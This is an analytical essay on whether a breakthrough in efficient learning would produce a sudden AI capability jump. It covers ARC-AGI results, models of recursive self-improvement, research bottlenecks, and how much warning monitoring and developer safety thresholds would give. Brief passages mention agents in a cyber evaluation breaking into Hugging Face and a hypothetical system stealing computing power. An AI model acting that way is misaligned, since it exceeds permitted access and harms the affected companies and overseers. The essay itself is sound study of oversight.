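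Search explains part of the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-2. The usual method is a "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and uses the errors to make a better attempt. ARC Prize (2025) considers these loops the main advance of that year. The company Poetiq added such a loop to Google's Gemini 3 Pro without changing the model itself, and the score rose from 31% to 54% while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

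Search can work even without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that looks for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. The winner of the 2025 competition, a neural system trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles, had scored 24% on the unpublished ones. Combining the two gave 31.53% on the 2026 competition's leaderboard, so the program solved some puzzles that the neural system couldn't.

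Competition entries with little computing power still score far below the best commercial model's 95.8%. ARC Prize stopped accepting entries for the 2026 competition on 2 November and plans to announce the results on 4 December. At the end of June, the leading entry on ARC-AGI-3 was "The Duck" by Tufa Labs. According to ARC Prize (2026), it uses a small open language model that plays each game by writing and running code, taking an action, and checking the result before writing more.

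Training and search explain the rise on ARC-AGI-3 less well. Developers could have trained their models on the public games and on thousands of similar ones they built, and they don't publish enough about their training for anyone to rule this out. But the unpublished games have their own rules, and a player has to use moves to check a guess. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited Claude Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently. Opus 5 had also begun to translate games into algebra, about six weeks before Astra did so more fluently.

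Search is also hard to separate from abstraction. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third set-up that let it run its own code. In a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find a path, then added one for combat and another for the guards' patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. The programs did the searching, but Astra had to work out from a few observations that the guards patrolled and that their patrols followed a pattern, which is close to what "fluid abstraction" means.

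### An ability that carries over only in part

Models that do well on one of the three benchmarks often don't do well on the next, which is evidence against a single ingredient behind all three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2026, according to the company's own figure, as listed by There's An AI For That. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. That score was low partly because the test harness discarded the model's reasoning.

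But the gap persists in later models. In November, ARC Prize listed Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Opus 5 scored less than nine points higher on the puzzles but about twelve times as high on the games. Both benchmarks require finding an unfamiliar rule. The games also require deciding what to try, remembering what happened and guessing the goal, and those abilities seem to have developed separately from rule-finding.

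The speed of each rise suggests that something does carry over from one benchmark to the next. The top score passed 60% about five years after the launch of ARC-AGI-1, but it took a little under eleven months on ARC-AGI-2 and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3, although each benchmark was designed to defeat the models of its day. Developers have also paid more attention to each new version, so some of the acceleration probably comes from effort aimed at the test.

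Another hint comes from ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields, published in 2026 by researchers at Tsinghua University, MIT and elsewhere. The benchmark varies how much help the model gets. Unizen AI, a Swedish company, cites results for 18 combinations of models and agent software. These combinations scored about 51 out of 100 on average when given a full description of the method to use, and about 27 when given only the objective and the data. The best score fell from 72 to 52.

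Today's systems are evidently much better at applying a method than at finding one. But the figures come second-hand from a company advertising its own product, and they include no human scores for comparison, which matters because people would also do worse without instructions. Unizen's product scored about 80 with no language model and no training, because the company had built a separate mathematical model for every task. This illustrates Chollet's warning that developers can raise a system's skill without making it more intelligent.

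The results suggest that models have gained part of the ability to handle novel problems. They can now find rules in small, fixed worlds that give quick feedback, but they still depend heavily on guidance when the method itself is unknown. Greenblatt and Patel expect a new ability to arrive in roughly this way.

### Whether the effects are late

Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was on trend. Someone who still expects a jump can reply that it hasn't had time to happen, but slow adoption by firms can't explain the delay, because the index measures models directly.

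A delay could have other causes. Developers might first use the new ability on the problems it suits best, such as mathematics and security, and need another generation of models to extend it to messier work. Or models might already find rules well but lose them when a session ends, in which case the benefits of fluid abstraction would appear only once models could also learn continually. This second possibility would change the original claim considerably, because two abilities would have been missing.

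A delayed effect is more plausible for some of these benchmarks than for others. By late November 2026, nearly two years had passed since o3's result on ARC-AGI-1, and companies had released several generations of models without a visible step in the index. Nine months had passed since the ARC-AGI-2 record exceeded 80%. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the strongest evidence of fluid abstraction of the three, was only eleven weeks old. That is too short a time for a developer to train and release a large new model that builds on whatever Astra does differently.

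## Whether AI research done by AI would enlarge the jump

When AI does AI research, each improvement can help produce the next. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, though METR (2026) points out that people use the term differently. Some apply it to any contribution that AI makes to its own development. Others reserve it for a loop so strong that growth becomes faster than exponential, or for research that no longer involves people.

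### When improvement feeds itself

Bostrom models the rate of improvement as effort divided by resistance. If 100 researchers raise some measure of AI capability by 10 points a year, AI assistants that doubled their output would raise the rate to 20 points, and so would a discovery that halved the work needed for each point. Together they would raise it to 40. A feedback loop arises when the system that researchers are improving supplies part of the effort. But resistance usually rises too, because researchers make the easiest improvements first, so the outcome depends on whether effort or resistance rises faster.

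Software efficiency doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half as much computation. In current growth models, when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, growth in software efficiency sustains itself only if each doubling of the total research done so far at least doubles that efficiency.

In the example below, each time efficiency doubles, the research the chips can do in a month also doubles. The first doubling takes 12 months. The two cases differ only in how much harder each doubling is than the last.

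| Doubling of efficiency | Research done per month | Months if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last | Months if it takes 3 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3rd | 4 | 6.8 | 27 |
| 4th | 8 | 5.1 | 40.5 |
| 5th | 16 | 3.8 | 60.8 |

If the factor is 1.5, doubling all the research done so far produces about 1.7 doublings of efficiency, which is above the threshold. The five doublings take about three years, and each comes sooner than the one before. If the factor is 3, doubling the research produces only about 0.6 of a doubling, and the same five doublings take 13 years, even though the research done per month still doubles with each one.

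If the pattern in the faster case continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after 48 months, which is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time needed to complete the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If building and testing a new system always took at least three months, the faster case would stop speeding up at the sixth doubling, though efficiency would still grow 16-fold a year.

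### Which comes first

AI could gain fluid abstraction before it can do AI research by itself, and then become a much better researcher. Or AI could automate AI research first, and then discover how to achieve fluid abstraction.

Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come before AI does AI research, and he thinks such research hardly matters to his case. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he explains why using Bostrom's relation, in which the rate of improvement is effort divided by resistance. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually assume that resistance is high and rising, but that effort will rise even faster. Byrnes thinks resistance will be low once someone finds the right paradigm. The 0 to 30 person-years of work he expects after that would need no special increase in effort. AI that does excellent AI research would appear during that work, but it would only shorten the last part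 of an already brief period.

He also thinks the competence that makes an AI that good at AI research will carry over to every other field, so by the time it can greatly improve itself, it will already be far more capable than people at nearly everything. He disagrees here with Yudkowsky, who has put more weight on AI's ability to do AI research.

Byrnes's conclusion follows if research ability arrives only with general competence. Language models are a partial counterexample, because they already do some AI research tasks well but struggle with unfamiliar jobs. Byrnes regards them as helpful tools, like Google or the programming library PyTorch, and doesn't expect them to find the new paradigm by themselves. He says he isn't sure he would care if they did, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

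According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes a similar sequence. Models would improve through scaling until they match people at AI research. Software would then improve very quickly inside data centres and yield a learner that needs no more examples than a person. That learner would then master thousands of jobs.

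With this order of events, the measured jump would be smaller. Suppose the ingredient adds as much capability as ten years of progress at today's rate. If automated research had already made progress ten times as fast, the same gain would equal only one year of progress at the new rate, and it would look like part of an acceleration that had already begun.

That is true only of a measure on which progress had already sped up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Recursive self-improvement requires only the narrow ones. Progress in programming and mathematics could therefore become very fast while progress in running a warehouse continued at its old pace. If the automated researchers then discovered a way for AI to learn efficiently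 on the job, the warehouse measure could jump even though the programming measure didn't.

### Whether AI could find what it lacks

Patel ended his June 2026 essay by asking whether AI systems that learn much less efficiently than people could still solve the remaining problems on the way to human-like learning, and promised to answer in a later post. Up to 1 October, the Dwarkesh Podcast feed listed three conversations about recursive self-improvement but no essay whose title clearly fits that promise. Patel introduced one of the conversations, a debate with Greenblatt titled *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, by writing that he had long been sceptical of runaway improvement. He expected shortages of computing power and human expert data to hold it back.

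Forethought calls one difficulty a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and code files about it. If an AI invented a replacement, only a few AI-written papers would explain it, and a model that learns slowly would be worse at working with the new design than with the old one. AI systems doing research might overtake people on familiar methods, then fall behind again on the methods they had invented.

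Developers could do this extra work, for example by having AI write millions of worked examples of the new technique. Forethought argues that the work would slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. If each doubling in the faster case above took 50% longer, the first three would take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months.

The argument is sound if research is a long series of similar steps, but finding fluid abstraction may be one unusually hard step near the beginning. Researchers can draw on a huge literature to improve a transformer, while a new way of learning may have little to do with that work. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems doing research will keep raising benchmark scores but remain worse at finding breakthroughs in efficient learning.

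Some measurements fit that worry. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. In a METR experiment reported by Cunningham and colleagues, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents made their first gains for less, but improved very little after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is only rough evidence of where they get stuck.

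A big enough search can sometimes make up for poor insight. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) uses "grasp" for how well a system performs with a given amount of work, and "grind" for success achieved through a great deal of work. He cites OpenAI's report that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Agents might also find a new learning method by grind, but testing one means training models with it, whereas a computer can check a formal proof with fairly little computation.

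Sunehag would call such a discovery recursive self-improvement only if it reduced the work needed for the next comparable improvement. A method that learned from few examples would probably meet that condition, because the AIs doing the research could use it to learn about their own field.

Even then, wide competence might not follow quickly. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that the data needed for most tasks doesn't exist. A more efficient learner would still lack that data, and automated researchers can't easily simulate a task or judge success at it before they understand it.

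Forethought answers that learning algorithms carry over to new fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can master either. Forethought thinks a learner as efficient as a person could gather the data it needed from the real world in a few months. Some skills would take longer, however good the learner was. For example, a forester has to wait decades to see how a way of thinning trees affects the timber.

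### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They assume that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year, so doubling effort doubles efficiency. Their other estimates imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to continue without extra people or chips, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

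The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which compounds at about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50% instead of 100%. The researchers conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but is probably getting stronger.

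They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold a year, for training small models, to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples each year, the required gain changes a great deal:

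| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, 9% per point would be enough. But research effort has probably been growing more than threefold a year lately, which would raise the threshold again. Two of the economists who wrote the paper call the calibration in METR's note "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

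Feedback can also enlarge a jump even if it doesn't sustain itself. Suppose a breakthrough doubles research productivity once. In the researchers' model, this eventually doubles software efficiency. At 9% per point, the more efficient AI adds about 0.56 of a doubling to research effort, which leads to another 0.56 of a doubling in efficiency, then 0.32, and so on. The total approaches 2.3 doublings, so efficiency ends up nearly five times as high instead of twice. If each round were 0.9 times the size of the last, the total would be ten doublings, or about a thousandfold. Most of the extra gain would come after the breakthrough, as a period of faster progress.

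AI companies' use of their own models has grown rapidly, but usage records provide little evidence about discoveries. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its staff moving from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to working with agents that write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the code merged per engineer each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

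The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August, according to a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A company can spend more on agents because they are valuable, or simply because it has more computing to give them. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at its usual rate through September, but most models released by then were probably too far along in development to benefit much from the summer's increase in spending.

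Evidence about the quality of research done by AI is mixed. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Company reports also show models beating people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem. The same models often fail at complicated debugging, where nobody has told them what to improve.

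Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a chance of 60% or more that AI research will be done without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he sees evidence that outsiders don't, but he also has an interest in the company's success. Others were more cautious about the effect on speed. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective computing would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. These forecasts are compatible with Clark's because AI could do all the research without speeding up progress. In the slower case in the table of doublings, AI does all the research from the start, and progress still slows.

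### Bottlenecks, and whether cheaper learning would remove them

Chollet argued in 2017 that self-improvement leads to steady progress, not an explosion. His main example of a self-improving system was science, where discoveries give scientists better tools for making further discoveries. The resources devoted to science have grown exponentially, yet he thought its progress had been roughly linear. He argued that when one part of such a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

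A model in Cunningham and colleagues' paper shows how this could happen in AI. Suppose training takes two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 to 55, but no further improvement to it can bring the total below 50, so progress would speed up for a while and then stall. Data from older industries also support Chollet, because steady progress in fields from farming to computer chips has required ever more research.

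Sunehag replies that progress can accelerate even if each advance takes more work, provided that the available resources grow faster still. AI differs from most sciences because its advances can increase those resources. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, whereas a better telescope doesn't create more astronomers. AI research may also progress a long way before it reaches a bottleneck. If the process that AI couldn't improve used only 1 of the 100 units, AI could cut the total almost a hundredfold before progress stalled.

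Computing for experiments is probably the most serious bottleneck. By one estimate, final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments took most of the rest. If a project needs four months of thinking and programming and six months of experiments, researchers who could think and program instantly would shorten it only from ten months to six. Better thinking might also reduce the number of experiments needed, but an attempt to measure how far thinking can replace experiments was inconclusive.

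Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing needed for each experiment. If that amount halved, the same chips could finish the six months of experiments in three, so AI research done by AI would remove part of its own bottleneck.

More efficient learning would speed up the feedback loop of AI improving AI only if it saved computing as well as data. The methods of Kim and colleagues saved data by using more computing on each token. Byrnes's algorithm would save both, so if he is right, the loop would face almost no shortage of computing. But by his account, this is also the case in which the loop matters least. If the breakthrough were instead an ingredient added to a large language model, experiments would still take a lot of computing, so feedback would be slower in the case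 where a gradual takeoff depended on it most.

Fluid abstraction could also help researchers learn more from each experiment. Suppose a team has 1,000 possible training settings to test. A researcher who worked out the underlying rule after 20 trials could skip nearly all the rest. This would save computing even if each trial used as much as before.

Some improvements show their value only in large models, so small trials may miss them. Forethought supposes that algorithms might improve only half as fast if computing for training stopped growing. Each doubling of research would then produce half as many doublings of efficiency. In the faster case above, that number would fall from 1.7 to about 0.85, and successive doublings would take 12, 13.5 and 15.2 months instead of speeding up. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly prevent an explosion driven by software alone.

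Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many methods that need large models because they expected to have ever more computing power and had little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, which they could test with little computing power. These might include a method that learns from as little data as a person does.

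## How much warning there would be

Outsiders can easily overlook a learning method that researchers can test on a few chips. How much warning regulators and safety testers get depends largely on where its early versions appear.

### Where early versions would appear

Byrnes expects the early signs to appear in papers that few people read. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that progress towards AGI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results online, and he thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate that work. He expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method is known, because he guesses that training will take little computing power. Knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it runs would then help a government only marginally.

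He doesn't expect products to give much warning either. The new systems would stay obscure until they were close to superintelligence, and cheap training would remove the pressure to earn money early. Engineers would also gain more by improving the system than by preparing it for customers. He allows that an early version might have profitable uses in robotics. But he told Liron in early 2026 that the branch of AI he worries about, reinforcement learning, was "kind of a forgotten backwater".

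If Byrnes is right, safety researchers have to work out how to give such a system acceptable goals, and how to test it securely, while it still looks unimportant. He thinks they can't count on weak versions to help, because any version good enough to contribute to this work could much more easily invent superintelligence.

Rules about large data centres may be more useful in his scenario than he suggests. They would not cover a training run on ten chips, but a small group would still have to rent many chips to run a million copies of the system. Governments could require cloud companies to report sudden large orders, which would give some warning unless the system stole the computing power or could do great harm with only a few copies.

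The missing ingredient might instead be an addition to language models. Nobody can monitor a researcher having an idea, but using the idea at full strength would probably take a large computing cluster, which officials could find. If Greenblatt is right that any new method will need a large cluster at first and will be used before it is complete, regulators can learn a lot by watching a few large companies and testing what they build.

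Even gradual progress may not leave enough time to react. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, because models have repeatedly matched people on tests that were expected to stay difficult for longer. A government that waits until it understands a risk thoroughly may therefore act too late. Rules that apply only to very large training runs can also miss gains within the present paradigm. In 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% in less than a year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, attribute this and similar gains largely to better techniques, not larger training runs.

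### Signs of cheaper learning

The most direct sign of a breakthrough would be a sharp fall in the amount of data a model needs to learn a new skill. A tester could invent a bookkeeping system that appears in no training text, give a model more and more worked examples, and count how many it needs to get 90% of new entries right. A fall from 1,000 examples to 500 over two generations of models, and then to 5 in the next, would be such a sign, even if the model's other scores had hardly changed. But developers don't publish such results regularly, and outside testers couldn't test a system that its makers kept to themselves.

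Small experiments could give an even earlier sign. Researchers can train models with an old and a new method, using increasing amounts of computing, and compare how fast their errors fall. In the invented example below, both methods start with the same error, but the new one's error falls twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

| Computing, relative to the smallest run | Error of the old method | Error of the new method |
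|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The old method would need another million times as much computing to match the new method's result in the last row. A small laboratory could see the curves separate at 100 times the computing of the smallest run, long before anyone paid for the largest. But it is hard to know which small-scale results will hold at larger scale. Many methods do well on toy problems and fail on larger ones, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so early comparisons would have understated it.

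OpenAI has proposed a related measure for large models, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI #196*, the company published a record of how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining and suggested using this measure to pace development. Perplexity would not capture improvements from later stages, such as training in reasoning, and it would be of little use for a learner that doesn't work by predicting text.

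Testers could also let a system practise for several hours on tasks it has never seen. Two systems might both solve 40% of the tasks at first, but after ten hours one might solve 45% and the other 85%. A single test before release would give them the same score, although the second learns much faster.

Even a test that includes practice can't set a firm limit on what a system could do if it keeps learning after release. Byrnes points out that such a system might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. If it couldn't break into a bank's network on Monday, that would be weak evidence about what it could do after a month of reading and experimenting. Developers would have to keep testing the system while customers were using it, often enough to keep up with what it learned.

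### What broad measures would miss

A large jump would be obvious on the Epoch Capabilities Index if Epoch AI could test the system. A jump equal to ten years of progress at the recent rate, for example, would be 150 points. A faster rate of progress would take longer to detect. If the rate doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, the best model would be 4.5 points above the old trend after about three and a half months, which is within the margin of error for o1-preview.

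Companies also have models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR published that figure in November 2026, about 13 months after the faster period began. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a one-time jump and no lasting change of pace.

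Time horizons have a different problem. METR estimates them by finding where a model starts to fail, so it needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model. A note on METR's running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, marks values above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's older set of tasks. Estimates below that were already imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress.

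The human completion times behind the estimates are uncertain too. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in these times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore better for detecting a lasting change in the rate of progress than a jump by one model.

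The same proportional gain in a model's time horizon may not always reflect the same improvement in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 requires a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A modest improvement could therefore look like a jump if it came in a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder for AI.

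METR has since developed a harder set of tasks. It includes much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

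Such tasks are closer to the ability in dispute than puzzles with fixed rules are. But with no useful designs so far, there is no trend to compare the first success with. Older benchmarks can barely measure further progress once models score 98% or more, as the best now do on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4.

Records of AI at work might avoid both problems. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online discussion of what could replace time horizons, mentions such records along with AI judges that estimate task difficulty. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records from OpenAI and Google already show much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's chart would predict. But these records exist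 only after a company has put a system to work, and Byrnes doubts that this will happen before superintelligence.

### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies have safety frameworks that link stronger precautions to thresholds of capability. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, concerns the speed of progress itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in effect since July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automated research must be a plausible cause. By that point, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development, according to Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

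This threshold suits a feedback loop better than an unexpected discovery. One sudden gain doesn't establish a sustained rate of progress, although Anthropic can act before it has the data because the threshold uses the word "expect". If human researchers made the breakthrough, automated research would not be the cause, so a doubling of the pace might not count. Anthropic would then have to rely on its tests for specific dangers, which help only if someone runs them soon after the gain.

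The threshold has already proved hard to apply. Anthropic's August risk report said the company's models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. In a filing for investors in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

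METR's review came out 16 weeks after 15 July. In that time, Anthropic finished training at least two more internal models. Outside reviewers working at that speed could explain a bend in the capability trend while it was still under way, but would probably describe a jump only after it had happened.

The public also has to take much of the assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. Byrnes sees the same dilemma with a new paradigm, because many others will build it if its discoverers publish, and nobody outside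 can evaluate the risk if they keep it secret.

Access like METR's still depends on company policy, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that AI developers should have to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It reports, for example, that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves in October, up from 23% in March. A legal duty to publish such figures would make a feedback loop at a large company easier to see, but it wouldn't reveal a new idea in a small laboratory.

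### Seven months from High to Critical

AI models can cross successive capability thresholds quickly even without a new paradigm. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level of cyber capability and a "Critical" level above it. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated a newly launched model as High for the first time, as a precaution. It named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level 208 days later, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. At its usual rate, the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 9 points in that time.

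OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, so the public had 25 days' notice of the designation. Defenders who needed a year to prepare for a Critical model would have had to start about five months before OpenAI announced a High model.

The two dates are when OpenAI made its decisions, and the abilities may have arrived earlier or later. In July, between the two designations, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is also easy to check automatically whether a hack succeeded, so more time may pass between thresholds in fields without such checks.

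Still, the interval gives a rough idea of how much a sudden breakthrough would matter for testing. A developer that tested its models every three months could expect about two rounds of tests in seven months, or about one if progress were twice as fast. A jump worth two years of progress could take a model from below High to above Critical between one test and the next.
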